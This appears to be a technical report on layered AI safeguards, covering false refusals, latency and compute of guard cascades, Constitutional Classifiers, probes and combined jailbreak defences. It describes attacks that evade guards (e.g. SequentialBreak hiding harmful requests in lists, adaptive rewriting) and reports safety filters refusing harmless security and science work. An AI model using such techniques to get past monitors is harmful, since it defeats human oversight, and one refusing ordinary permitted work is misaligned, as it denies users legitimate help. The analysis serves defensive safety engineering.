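False refusals most affect users whose legitimate work resembles an attack. Two days after Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, 凤凰网科技's *网络安全研究人员质疑Anthropic Fable安全护栏过于严格* (2026) reported complaints from security researchers. Valentina Palmiotti of IBM X-Force found that the model refused even harmless tasks, such as reading a blog post. Matt Suiche found that a request to write secure code counted as cybersecurity work, though he still thought it better to start with strict safeguards and loosen them later. In August, Antipov's *ИИ отказался расследовать инцидент. Фильтры безопасности начали мешать разбирать реальные атаки* (2026) described a case from Cisco's security group, Talos, in which safety filters hindered the investigation of a real attack.

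Fixing one weakness can add false refusals elsewhere. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how Amazon researchers got past the model's safeguards and had it identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The security benefit was probably small, since Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities.

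According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5's score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, also fell from 93.18% to 55.56% with its safeguards active. If blocked questions counted as wrong, the safeguards blocked roughly 40% of a harmless exam. The exam is full of advanced biology and chemistry, so it is very different from ordinary traffic, but it may be closer to what a scientist asks.

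Anthropic has since narrowed its classifiers. Besides the 85% cut in biology interventions, some users could expect roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). By then, false refusals had a commercial cost. Joseph Perla, founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions.

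Developers can also reduce the effect of a false refusal by sending the blocked request to another model. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that most requests blocked on Fable go to a less capable Opus model, which has its own safeguards. The user then gets no answer only if both sets of safeguards block the request. If the first set wrongly blocked 4.9% of harmless requests and the second blocked a tenth of those, 0.49% would go unanswered. The real share depends on how often both sets block the same harmless request.

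The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text that the user never typed can trigger them. That text stays in the conversation after the fallback, so a user who switches back to Fable may trigger the same block again. False refusals can also cost users money. To discourage coordinated attacks on its safeguards, Anthropic charges for certain requests that it blocks before any output, in the categories with the lowest false-positive rates. These include requests blocked by the biology classifier. Anthropic does not charge for cybersecurity requests blocked at that stage, which suggests that false alarms are more common there.

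AI researchers faced a different problem: Fable 5's limits on helping to develop other language models were initially invisible. After the backlash, Anthropic announced that these requests would visibly fall back to another model and that its API would return a reason, according to a statement quoted by blogger Simon Willison. This change does not reduce false refusals, but it lets users recognise them and rephrase the request or go elsewhere.

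Better classifiers cannot prevent every false refusal, because someone developing a live vaccine may need to grow the same pathogen as someone planning an attack, and might ask the same question in the same words. To distinguish them, the model developer needs information about the user. Anthropic uses "trust signals" from users' accounts when it refines the safeguards on its Opus models, and has verification programmes that give approved security and life-science professionals less restricted access to some models. OpenAI runs a similar programme for cybersecurity. Fable still redirects many requests about virology, toxicology and drug design, and Anthropic acknowledges that the model is not yet usable for professional biology research.

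## How do delay and computing cost add up, and how does the order of layers change them?

Layered checks add delay and computing cost even to harmless requests that every layer lets through. If the checks run in series, their delays add up. If they run in parallel, the user waits only for the slowest one, but the developer still pays for all of them.

### Delays in series and in parallel

Slow cases accumulate as well. Suppose a layer usually takes 20 milliseconds but takes 500 for 1% of requests, perhaps because its server is busy. If five such layers run in series and their slow cases are independent, 4.9% of requests (1 − 0.99⁵) meet at least one slow layer. The other 95.1% wait 100 milliseconds. A sixth layer adds 20 milliseconds to the typical wait, but it raises the share of slow requests to 5.9%. The 95th percentile, the delay that 95% of requests stay within, rises from 100 to 600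 milliseconds.

Running the five layers in parallel cuts the typical wait to 20 milliseconds, but 4.9% of requests are still slow because the user must wait for the slowest check. If the slow cases have a common cause, such as overloaded hardware that all the layers share, only 1% of requests are slow. But if the layers run in series, each of those requests waits for five slow layers, a total of 2.5 seconds.

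In a veto stack, the order of the layers hardly affects the compute used on ordinary traffic, because a harmless request has to pass all of them. If two layers use 1 and 3 units of compute per request and each blocks 1% of traffic, running the 1-unit layer first uses 1 + 0.99 × 3 = 3.97 units on average, and running it second uses 3.99.

Order matters much more for the requests that a layer blocks. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, tested safeguards for household robots in a simulator. When a text-only guard model checked the instruction before the robot planned anything, the attacks it blocked ended after 2% to 6% of the time an unprotected robot needed for the same tasks. When the same guard model checked the finished plan, the figure was 30% to 88%, because the robot had already done the planning.

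A check can also run while the protected model writes its answer. Kariyappa and Suh (2026), in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, tested this with monitors that look for messages that conflict with higher-priority instructions, such as the developer's. One monitor read the conversation while the model began to answer. If it found a conflict, the system discarded the draft and restarted with a warning. On requests without a conflict, this monitor raised the median delay by 17%, compared with 48% for a monitor that reviewed the finished draft.

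The slower monitor can catch violations that appear only in the answer, and it worked better on fixed tests of rule-following. But when an attacker adapted its prompts to GPT-5.3, the parallel monitor cut successful attacks by 45% and the slower one by 30%. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026) describes a similar parallel arrangement that restarts the model only for harmful inputs, so it adds less delay when harmful requests are rarer.

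### How long do individual checks take?

The kind of check can matter far more than the number of checks. *Evaluating Prompt Injection Defenses for Educational LLM Tutors* (2026) reports an average delay of 2.5 milliseconds for a whole stack of local checks, starting with one that looks for text patterns. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a guard model that outputs a single token that means allow or block. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) compares a guard model that writes out its reasoning with one trained to do similar reasoning internally, in a single pass. The table combines these figures with those for the robots.

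| Check | Delay |
|---|---|
| Fixed rules for robots | Close to 0 |
| Stack of local checks for a tutoring system | 2.5 milliseconds |
| Guard model that outputs one token | 19–25 milliseconds (median) |
| Guard model that reasons internally, verdict only | 0.07 seconds |
| The same model, also marking the harmful phrases | 0.5 seconds |
| Fine-tuned classifiers for robots | 0.12–0.60 seconds per task |
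| Guard model that writes out its reasoning | 9.8 seconds |
| Robot safeguards that consult general language models | 7.6–22.8 seconds per task |

The hardware and tasks differ, so only the large gaps are informative. The single-token model's figure also excludes network delays, and one call in ten took longer than about 60 milliseconds.

Written reasoning caused most of the delay in Islam and colleagues' comparison but added little accuracy. On the test data most like their training data, the two models' F1 scores, which combine missed attacks and false alarms, were 89.1 with written reasoning and 88.9 without it. Processing 50 inputs together cut the slower model's computing time per input from 9.8 to 0.66 seconds, but the whole batch took about 33 seconds, so the wait for results was longer.

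A developer who wants an explanation for each decision can avoid some of this delay by asking for the verdict first. *Protect* (2025) describes a guard model that answers in this order. The system can block or pass a request as soon as the verdict arrives, without waiting for the explanation.

### Checking an answer while it streams

Chatbots usually display an answer as they write it, a word or so at a time. If a safeguard can check only complete answers, the developer has to either hold the text back until the check finishes or display it and accept that users may read harmful content before the system cuts it off.

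*SentGuard* (2026) describes a compromise in which the system checks each sentence while the model writes the next one and displays only the sentences that pass. Suppose a model writes 20 sentences at half a second each, and any check takes a tenth of a second. If the system holds back the whole answer, the first words appear after 10.1 seconds. With sentence-by-sentence checks, they appear after 0.6 seconds, and the rest follow at the model's normal pace. However, the system must run 20 checks instead of one, each on an unfinished answer.

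An unfinished answer may look harmless even when it is clearly heading toward harmful content. In *Predict, Don't React*, Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) trained a guard model to predict how harmful the likely continuations are, instead of judging only the text so far. On 813 harmful answers, their largest version flagged 92.6% by the end of the first harmful sentence, flagged 2.5% later and missed 4.9%. Even when the flag came by the end of that sentence, a user who saw the text immediately might already have read most of it.

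After a classifier correctly flags an answer, the system still has to stop the text promptly. When Anthropic paid outsiders to attack the first version of its Constitutional Classifiers, one report at first looked like a universal jailbreak. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) attributes it to a software error that let testers receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer. Testing the classifier alone would not have revealed the error.

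Frequent checks create more chances for false refusals, because a single false alarm at any token halts the whole answer (*Kelp*, 2025). If a classifier wrongly flagged one token in 100,000, and its errors were independent, it would interrupt about 0.5% of harmless 500-token answers. Developers can reduce false refusals by requiring evidence from more than one token. Kavumba and colleagues' system acts only after two consecutive alarms, and Anthropic's newer probe averages its scores over neighbouring tokens. Both methods slightly delay the system's reaction to real harm.

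### What a cascade costs

A cascade saves computation by running its expensive stage on only some requests. Let c₁ be the cost per request of the first stage, c₂ the cost of the second, and e the share of requests that the first stage escalates. The first stage checks everything and the second checks only a share e, so the average cost is:

C = c₁ + e × c₂

This is lower than the cost of running the second stage on every request if e is below 1 − c₁/c₂. *CT0* (2026) derives this condition for a cybersecurity model that either answers at once or writes its answer out.

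In one of Anthropic's cascades, the first stage used about a third as much compute per request as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic. If c₂ is the second stage's compute per request, the cascade used an average of 0.333c₂ + 0.1c₂ = 0.433c₂, less than half of what running the second stage on all traffic would have used. The first stage accounted for 0.333/0.433, or 77%, of the total. Halving the number of escalated requests would have cut the total by only about 12%, so the developer had more to gain from reducing the first stage's compute.

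A probe is such a first stage. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a 4-billion-parameter guard model needs about 8 billion. If c₁ is close to zero and the probe escalates 5.5% of traffic, the average computing cost is about 0.055c₂, an eighth of the earlier cascade's.

A safeguard that needs few operations can still add a long delay. *PGuard* (2026), which describes a safeguard built into the system that runs the model, attributes much of the added time to updates that ran one token at a time and to processors waiting for each other. Its fixes include processing stretches of the prompt in parallel and delivering risk scores while the model continues generating text.

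The average cost is also a poor guide to the delay of the slowest requests. If a cascade escalates 5.5% of traffic and each request waits for its verdict, the typical request waits only for the first stage, but the 95th-percentile delay includes both stages.

A longer cascade can save money overall but still contain a stage that wastes it. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) gives an example with stages that cost 1, 2 and 100 units per request. The example concerns models that answer questions, but the arithmetic also applies to safeguards. If the cheapest stage settles no requests and the middle one settles 99% of them, the average cost is 1 + 2 + 0.01 × 100 = 4. This is far less than the 100 it would cost to use only the most expensive stage, but removing the cheapest stage would reduce the average to 3.

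A stage that settles few requests can still lower the average cost. In another of the paper's examples, the cheapest stage settles only 10% of requests, but removing it raises the average cost from 12.8 to 22, because twice as many requests then reach the most expensive stage. A developer therefore has to compare the whole cascade with and without each stage, and repeat the comparison as traffic changes.

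### What the first stage clears, the second never checks

The saving comes from requests that the expensive stage never checks, so that stage cannot correct the first one's misses. Let m₁ be the share of attacks that the first stage clears and m₂ the share of escalated attacks that the second clears. Similarly, let f₁ be the share of harmless requests that the first stage escalates and f₂ the share of those that the second refuses. Then:

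miss rate = m₁ + (1 − m₁)m₂

false-refusal rate = f₁ × f₂

These rules are the reverse of those for a veto stack. Suppose the first stage clears 1% of attacks and flags 10% of harmless requests, while the second clears 5% of attacks and flags 0.5% of harmless requests. If their errors are independent, the two arrangements perform very differently:

| Arrangement | Attacks missed | Harmless requests refused |
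|---|---|---|
| Veto stack | 0.05% | 10.45% |
| Cascade | 5.95% | 0.05% |

Developers can therefore let the first stage of a cascade flag many harmless requests, and they need to, because later stages never check the attacks that the first stage clears.

Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (November 2026), in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, first tried to spare harmless requests the added defences by using a classifier as a gate and applying those defences only to prompts it flagged as risky. Of 300 harmful requests, the gate cleared 116, which went to the model without added defences. These made up 39% of the harmful requests but 73% of the successful attacks, so a cleared request was about four times as likely to succeed as a flagged one.

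Bayoumi and colleagues removed the gate and applied two layers to every request. The first marks the user's text as data and adds a safety reminder, which takes almost no computation. The second has the same model reread its answer outside the original conversation and give a one-word verdict, which takes one extra pass through the model.

On the small open model Qwen2.5-7B, a fixed set of attacks succeeded 34.0% of the time with no defence and 26.3% with the gated design. The new input layer alone lowered the success rate to 18.3%, and adding the answer check lowered it to 9.7%. The comparison with the gated design doesn't isolate the gate's effect, because the two designs also used different defences.

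Even against the final design, an attacker with ten attempts per goal succeeded on 45.0% of goals on Qwen and 11.7% on Llama-3.1-8B. False refusals on a benchmark of harmless but alarming prompts rose from 9.6% to 19.6% on Qwen and from 8.0% to 25.6% on Llama. The answer check caused only 16 of the 49 false refusals on Qwen and four of the 64 on Llama. It used more computing power than the other layer but caused fewer false refusals, and on Qwen it nearly halved the success of the fixed attacks.

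Escalation is also of limited use when both stages make the same mistakes. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested a cascade that sends uncertain cases from the Jev model to GPT-6. Jev made 75 errors on one benchmark, and GPT-6 made 15 of the same errors, so even perfect escalation could have corrected no more than 60. Escalating to a worse judge can make results worse. In the *CT0* experiments, the cascade scored 14.2 points below the fast stage alone at recognising refusals, which the fast stage already did almost perfectly.

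### Constitutional Classifiers, from two classifiers to a probe

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are the best-documented case of a developer reducing the delay and computation that safeguards add. Sharma and colleagues trained the first generation on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content. One classifier checked the user's input, and another checked the answer at every token.

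Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype by trying to get it to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 actively took part, spending more than 3,000 hours in total. Nobody submitted an attack that got it to answer all ten in even half the detail that an unprotected model gave. On a sample of the testers' prompts, attacks succeeded 14% of the time against safety training alone, 2% with the input classifier added, and 0.5% with both classifiers.

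However, the prototype would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. Anthropic then built a more practical version, which added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate and 23.7% to the computing cost. It cut the success rate of automated attacks from 86% to under 5%, but the human testers had not attacked it. The evidence of resistance to people therefore comes from a different system than the evidence of modest overhead. Anthropic later wrote that its bug-bounty programme for the first generation had found one universal jailbreak.

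Further testing exposed attacks that split a request into harmless-looking pieces or disguised the answer. Anthropic responded by replacing both classifiers with its exchange classifier, which was more robust but required 50% more computation. To reduce that computation, Anthropic first put a smaller classifier in front of it, then replaced the smaller classifier with a probe. When the probe escalates an exchange, the system combines the probe's score, weighted 0.55, with the external classifier's score, weighted 0.45.

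The table shows Cunningham and colleagues' results. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets detailed answers to more than five of eight weapons questions.

| System | Computing cost, relative to the two classifiers | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.019 | 0.073% |
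| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 28% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe plus classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The final system uses about a fortieth as much computation as the exchange classifier, but the cascade design accounts for only part of that saving. A newer, more efficient classifier cut computation by a factor of three. Adding the first stage brought the total reduction to a factor of 5.4, and replacing that stage with a probe cut the remaining computation by a factor of eight. Anthropic estimates that the final system adds roughly 1% to the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4.

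Refusals fell by less than the headline figure of 87%, which Anthropic gets by comparing the new rate of 0.05% with the original 0.38%. The original rate came from a sample of 5,000 conversations, so it represents about 19 extra refusals. Cunningham and colleagues measured a later version of the two-classifier system, which refused 0.073% of traffic. Against that rate, the drop is about a third. The final system also refuses slightly more than the exchange classifier or the earlier cascade. The 0.05% rate is for traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025 and is not a current figure for Anthropic's products.

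The vulnerability counts are too low to rank the systems with confidence. At the two-classifier system's rate, testers would have found about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 attempts, with roughly a 12% chance of finding one or none. The systems also protected different Claude models, and the questions and rewards changed between rounds.

Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system in 1,736 hours of testing. Nobody found one for the earlier cascade during its bounty programme either, by the stricter standard that a jailbreak must match an unprotected model's level of detail. But experts outside the programme later found universal jailbreaks for that cascade, using automated tools and considerable effort. A bounty programme can therefore miss attacks that better-equipped people would find.

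### Two-stage monitors at Google and OpenAI

Google DeepMind tested a similar arrangement for cyberattack requests to Gemini, but with two thresholds. Requests that the probe scores below the lower threshold count as harmless, and those it scores above the upper one count as harmful. Gemini 2.5 Flash classifies the requests in between. A false alarm no longer requires both stages to flag a request, because a probe score above the upper threshold is enough.

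Kramár and colleagues found that this cascade made fewer weighted errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the computing cost. By the cost formula, the cascade sent at most 2% of requests to Flash. Sending 8% reduced the errors further, though the margins of error were wide. Google uses misuse probes in production, but Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

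*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) compares three ways to choose which requests to escalate from a probe to a more expensive model: those with the highest, lowest or middle scores. Escalating the middle scores makes sense if the probe is least reliable there. Escalating only high scores, as Anthropic does, concentrates the second stage on possible false refusals, but attacks with low scores never reach it.

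OpenAI's monitor also has two stages, but its fast first classifier looks for a topic, such as biology, while Anthropic's looks for signs of an attack. A topic filter can catch a jailbreak just by recognising its subject, though a request disguised as being about something else might still get past it. It also sends ordinary biology questions to the second stage, so the computing the monitor uses depends on how many users ask about the subject.

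### Do probes and external classifiers catch different attacks?

Cunningham and colleagues' probe and external classifier have a relatively low correlation, which suggests that they complement each other. On about 7,000 exchanges from past attempts to jailbreak Claude, the two together let fewer attacks through than either did alone. They also worked better than two external classifiers combined, even though the probe adds almost no computation.

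Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights for each combination using the same data on which they reported its success, which makes the results look somewhat better than they would on new attacks. Equal weights worked nearly as well for the probe and classifier, so the choice probably matters little for that pair. They also measured how similarly the safeguards ranked the exchanges, rather than how often both missed the same attack, so their result cannot be converted into phi or a joint miss rate.

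These findings are compatible with the failure of Alotaibi and Ahmed's Vicuna probe against an adaptive attacker, because nobody had adapted Anthropic's exchanges to evade its probe. Anthropic's probe also reads every layer of a much stronger model and was trained on many examples, whereas the Vicuna probe read a single layer. Two safeguards can complement each other on existing attacks even if a new attack could defeat one or both.

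Anthropic's human testers adapted their attacks to the final system and found only one high-risk vulnerability, which is encouraging for the combination of probe and classifier. But they did not attack the two separately under the same conditions, so it is unclear how much the different strengths of the probe and the classifier contributed to the result.

Because the probe runs first, the classifier checks only the exchanges that the probe escalates and can't catch an attack that the probe misses. Anthropic keeps the threshold for escalation low, and the probe escalates about 110 exchanges for every one that the system refuses. An attack therefore has to score fairly low on the probe to avoid the classifier.

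## How should a set of safeguards be chosen?

A developer can always catch more attacks by refusing more requests, so a comparison between two sets of safeguards is fair only if both refuse the same share of harmless requests. To keep that share constant when adding a layer, a developer usually has to raise the thresholds of the existing layers, which makes each of them miss more attacks. The new layer has to catch enough attacks to make up for those misses.

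### What a second layer gains on a fixed budget

Suppose a developer is willing to refuse 1% of harmless requests. A layer gives every request a score. Harmless scores follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve with a standard deviation of 1, and harmful scores follow the same curve shifted up by three standard deviations. If the layer refuses a share f of harmless requests, its miss rate is:

m = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − f) − 3)

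Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. A single layer can use the whole 1%, which puts its threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the harmless average and 0.67 below the harmful average, so it misses 25.0% of attacks.

Two layers of the same quality can use 0.5% each. Their thresholds rise to 2.58, and each misses 33.6%. The identity for joint miss rates gives:

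J = 0.336² + (0.336 × 0.664)φ = 0.113 + 0.223φ

| Safeguards | Attacks missed |
|---|---|
| One layer | 25.0% |
| Two layers, phi of 0 | 11.3% |
| Two layers, phi of 0.4 | 20.2% |
| Two layers, phi of 0.62 | 25% |
| Two layers, phi of 0.8 | 29.1% |

With a phi above about 0.62, the pair is worse than the single layer. This break-even point changes little with the quality of the layers. It is 0.56 if the curves are two standard deviations apart and 0.58 if they are four apart. Claude Haiku and Claude Opus, two of the judges that Yang tested, had a phi of 0.43. At that phi, the pair here would miss 21%, slightly better than the single layer's 25%. The 21% is only a rough estimate, because phi changes with the thresholds.

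The calculation assumes that the two layers' false refusals barely overlap. If those refusals are independent, the combined rate is 0.9975%, just under the 1% budget. If both layers refuse the same harmless requests, each can refuse the full 1% of them, and the pair misses 6.3% of attacks when the misses are independent. With this complete overlap in false refusals, the pair is never worse than one layer.

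Real scores may not follow normal curves, especially at the extremes, where these thresholds lie. Attackers can also change the scores, as the adaptive attacker did with the middle-layer probe on Vicuna.

### One strong layer or several weaker ones

The worse a second safeguard is, the stronger the case for using the good one alone. Daugman's *Combining Multiple Biometrics* gives an example with two independent identity checks. The weaker check wrongly accepts 1% of impostors and wrongly rejects 1% of genuine users, while both rates are 0.1% for the stronger one. With 100,000 impostors and 100,000 genuine users, the stronger check alone makes 200 errors. Requiring everyone to pass both checks cuts accepted impostors from 100 to 1 but raises rejected users from 100 to 1,099, so total errors rise to 1,100.

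Daugman counts both kinds of error equally. With the same numbers, a veto stack produces 99 fewer misses and 999 more false refusals, which is worthwhile if a miss is more than about ten times as bad as a false refusal. However, the example has equal numbers of impostors and genuine users. If only one request in 10,000 is harmful, the stack adds about 100,000 false refusals for each miss it avoids. A developer might accept that many to prevent a pandemic, but not to prevent rude language.

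Moving the thresholds helps, as Daugman notes, but it doesn't make a very weak layer worth adding. The next table uses the same 1% budget and strong layer as the earlier calculation but varies the quality of the second layer. Each layer uses half the budget.

| Distance between the second layer's curves | Second layer's miss rate | Both miss, if independent | Phi above which the pair is worse than the strong layer alone |
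|---|---|---|---|
| 3 standard deviations | 34% | 11.3% | 0.62 |
| 2 standard deviations | 72% | 24.1% | 0.04 |
| 1 standard deviation | 94% | 31.6% | Always worse |

An unequal split can do a little better. Giving the layer in the middle row only a fifth of the budget lowers the joint miss rate to 22.5%.

The best argument for a second layer is that an attacker may get around the first. Suppose an attack makes harmful requests score like harmless ones on one layer. A developer using only that layer would miss 99% of them, while a developer using two equally good, independent layers would miss 33%. Something like this happened to the guard model that Alotaibi and Ahmed tested, which let through six times as many attacks from the rewriting attacker as from the recombining one. The refusal-priming prompt had the opposite pattern, so the two seem to complement each other, but the prompt refused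 more harmless requests than most developers would accept.

Software engineers have similarly argued over whether to spend a budget on several versions of a program or on one good version. Hatton concluded in *N-version Design vs. One Good Version* (1997) that several diverse versions are better, especially where failure has serious consequences. Lui Sha compared the options under a limited budget in 2001 and almost always preferred a single reliable version, according to the blog post *N-Version Programming... For the nth Time* (2009).

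Hatton's conclusion depends on how much diversity helps when the versions are already good, and the evidence on that is mixed. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, reanalysed the 27 student programs from the 1986 experiment. Voting among three programs cut the average failure rate by a factor of 19. This factor fell to 7 when they removed the four worst programs, but rose to 92 when they removed the fifteen worst. In NASA's data, voting tended to help less when single versions were more reliable, and it cut the failure rate by a factor of only 2 to 5 in the four most reliable conditions. Littlewood and colleagues conclude that a developer has to measure the dependence between versions to know whether diversity is worth its cost.

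### Three combinations from fifteen defences

In September 2026, Luo and Han published a systematic search for good combinations, using 19 attacks and 15 defences. They first sorted the attacks into five groups and tested them on six models. Each attack had 5 to 80 attempts per harmful goal, with the same number for all attacks in a group, and a goal counted as achieved if any attempt worked. They chose five strong attacks to represent the rest. They dropped the group of attacks that use a persona for the model to play, because on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 those attacks worked less often than asking directly.

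Luo and Han then considered three stages: guards on the input, changes to the input and guards on the output. For each stage, they ranked sets of defences by how well three models still answered ordinary instructions, and kept the best four sets of each size. They tested these against the five attacks on Vicuna and GPT-3.5. Finally, they combined the best sets across stages and recommended three stacks for different priorities.

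| Priority | Layers | Average cut in attack success | Change in answer quality | Size of safeguards (parameters) | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Prompt Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard on the input, a safety reminder, then Llama Guard, WildGuard and GuardReasoner on the output | 97.4% | −9.2% | 43.1 billion | 2.16 seconds |
| Answer quality | Prompt Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard on the input, Llama Guard and WildGuard on the output | 94.6% | −7.8% | 35.1 billion | 0.48 seconds |
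| Efficiency | Prompt Guard and WildGuard on the input | 86.7% | −9.6% | 7.1 billion | −0.02 seconds |

Answer quality here means how often a judge model preferred the answers to those of a reference model. The negative delay probably arises because a blocked request needs no answer. Most of the delay in the security stack comes from GuardReasoner, which writes out its reasoning. Without the safety reminder, adding GuardReasoner to the answer-quality stack increased the reduction in attack success from 94.6% to 95.9% and the delay from 0.48 to 2.60 seconds.

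Luo and Han also tried the three stacks on two newer models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with 200 harmful goals from a different benchmark. Without the safeguards, neither model refused any of 250 harmless but alarming prompts. In each cell below, the first figure is for GPT-5.4-mini and the second for Gemini.

| Priority | Average cut in attack success | Goals achieved by the most successful attack | False refusals |
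|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 100% and 96.3% | 0% and 16.5% | 7.6% and 8.0% |
| Answer quality | 92.3% and 96.1% | 1% and 13% | 8.0% and 7.2% |
| Efficiency | 90.4% and 84.8% | 21.5% and 57% | 1.2% and 1.2% |

The average percentage cut in attack success is a poor basis for choosing between these stacks. On GPT-5.4-mini, the answer-quality and efficiency stacks have similar average cuts, but an attacker who picked the best of the five attacks would achieve 1% of goals against one and 21.5% against the other. A fall from 2% to 0.5% is a 75% cut, so it counts for more in the average than a fall from 52% to 21.5%, which is a 59% cut.

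The two measures of the burden on harmless users also rank the stacks differently. The efficiency stack lowered answer quality the most but had by far the fewest false refusals. Luo and Han found that many of the other stacks' false refusals were extreme borderline cases, such as questions about a fictional character's credit card details. A developer whose users rarely ask such questions might care more about answer quality.

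All these figures come from attacks that Luo and Han chose for their success against undefended models. Nobody adapted the attacks to the stacks, so a determined attacker would probably do better. The tests on newer models used new goals but the same five attacks.

### Did the output guards fail independently?

In Luo and Han's data, the four output guards, each used alone, cut attack success by 67%, 71%, 16% and 67% on average. By a rough estimate, all four together would leave about 3% of the original successes if they failed independently (0.33 × 0.29 × 0.84 × 0.33). They actually left about 12%.

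Most of that gap comes from averaging over attacks. One of the five, SequentialBreak, hides the harmful request among others, for example in a list of exam questions. It achieved 97% of goals against Llama Guard, about 90% against GuardReasoner and at least 60% against WildGuard, and it accounts for 83% of the successes that remained with all four guards in place. If the guards' results are multiplied separately for each attack and model and then averaged, the prediction is 12.6%, almost exactly the observed figure. This fits Eckhardt and Lee's model of uneven difficulty, except that the hard cases here are whole attacks instead of single inputs.

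The close match doesn't prove that the guards are independent within each attack, because the errors for two attacks happen to cancel. For one attack, which adds an optimised string of text to the request, multiplication predicts success on less than 1% of goals, but the true figure was 5% to 6%. For the other, which has a language model rewrite the request, it predicts 6% to 8%, but the true figure was 2% to 3%. Repeated attempts also complicate the comparison. Different attempts can beat different guards when each guard runs alone, but a single attempt has to beat all four when they run together. When the attacker tried each version of an attack only once, multiplication predicts that 3.7% of successes would remain, but 6.8% did.

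Combinations of input and output guards did much better than either group alone because each group is strong against the attack that the other handles poorly. The four output guards, with 31 billion parameters in total, let SequentialBreak achieve about half of its goals, while Prompt Guard and WildGuard on the input, with 7.1 billion parameters, cut that to 9% or 10%. The same input guards let the rewriting attack achieve 43% to 57% of its goals, compared with 2% or 3% for the output guards.

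### A procedure for choosing layers

A developer should first set limits on false refusals, delay and computation. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) describes a guardrail for production systems whose design constraints include a delay of typically under 50 milliseconds and control of false positives. Luo and Han considered a fixed limit on lost answer quality, such as 10%, but found it hard to justify because their measure is only relative. A developer can set a limit on the false-refusal rate directly because its meaning is clear.

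The developer has to measure that rate on text like what its users write, because a threshold set on ordinary instructions can block a far larger share of other kinds of harmless requests. This happened with Alotaibi and Ahmed's middle-layer probe. *COGNIT-Guard* reports that one classifier wrongly flagged 35.7% of a set of legitimate legal and compliance questions, apparently because they contained alarming words.

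The next step is to attack each candidate layer and drop those that change nothing. Four of the seven safeguards around Vicuna returned the undefended model's answer to nearly every adversarial prompt, so the test has to include the model without safeguards for comparison. Among Luo and Han's output guards, XGuard is a candidate for removal because adding it to Llama Guard and WildGuard raised the average reduction in attack success only from 83.7% to 84.6% and added 8 billion parameters.

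This test needs to include several kinds of attack. A filter for improbable text did nothing against four of Luo and Han's five attacks but stopped nearly all attempts at the fifth, so it may be worth keeping just to stop that attack. The test also needs to be run on the developer's own model. In *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 11 defences on six open models, using plain harmful requests. An instruction to put safety first reduced the share of requests that DeepSeek's model answered from 18% to 7.5%, the best result for that model. The same instruction raised the share that Llama 3.1 answered from 7.5% to 26%.

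From the layers that remain, a developer should prefer ones that work differently from each other and are good at catching the threat in question. Both conditions matter. Yang's fixed rules added more to three language-model judges than a fourth judge did, but the list of 50 patterns, which also worked differently from the judges, added almost nothing. Yang predicts that a weak layer that resembles the existing ones would add nothing, but had no such layer to test. The methods engineers use against common-cause failures, such as having separate teams build the layers from separate data, also apply here.

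Next, the developer measures added coverage by testing the new layer on attacks that get past the existing stack. The result depends on which safeguards are already in place. Luo and Han's safety reminder cut attack success by 18% on its own. Adding it to the two input guards raised the reduction from 82.3% to 85.6%, but adding it to Llama Guard and WildGuard on the output brought no further reduction and lowered answer quality. The developer should also count the harmless requests that only the new layer refuses, and compare that number with the added coverage.

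Finally, the developer has to test the assembled stack against an attacker who can adapt to it and on ordinary harmless traffic. Alotaibi and Ahmed's assembled stacks let through more attacks and refused more harmless prompts than tests of the separate layers had predicted. If the stack exceeds its budget, the developer can remove one layer at a time and repeat both tests, which takes only seven more rounds for a seven-layer stack. If a layer that takes little compute only decides what one that takes more will check, the tests have to cover the whole cascade, because misses and false refusals combine differently there.

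### The upkeep of a diverse stack

Every extra layer is another component that can change. In Yang's study, an older version of Claude Opus answered 50 batches, and in 36 of them the only sign of the change was a field in the records that named the model used. A developer who didn't keep such records would not have known that a safeguard had been replaced.

A new version can also change the balance between the two kinds of error. In Yang's main results, Claude Sonnet 5 wrongly flagged four of the 379 harmless actions. In a later repeat, Sonnet 4.6 missed far fewer dangerous actions but wrongly flagged 76 harmless ones. Either version might suit some set of safeguards, but a developer who had based a limit on false refusals on Sonnet 5 would have exceeded it with Sonnet 4.6.

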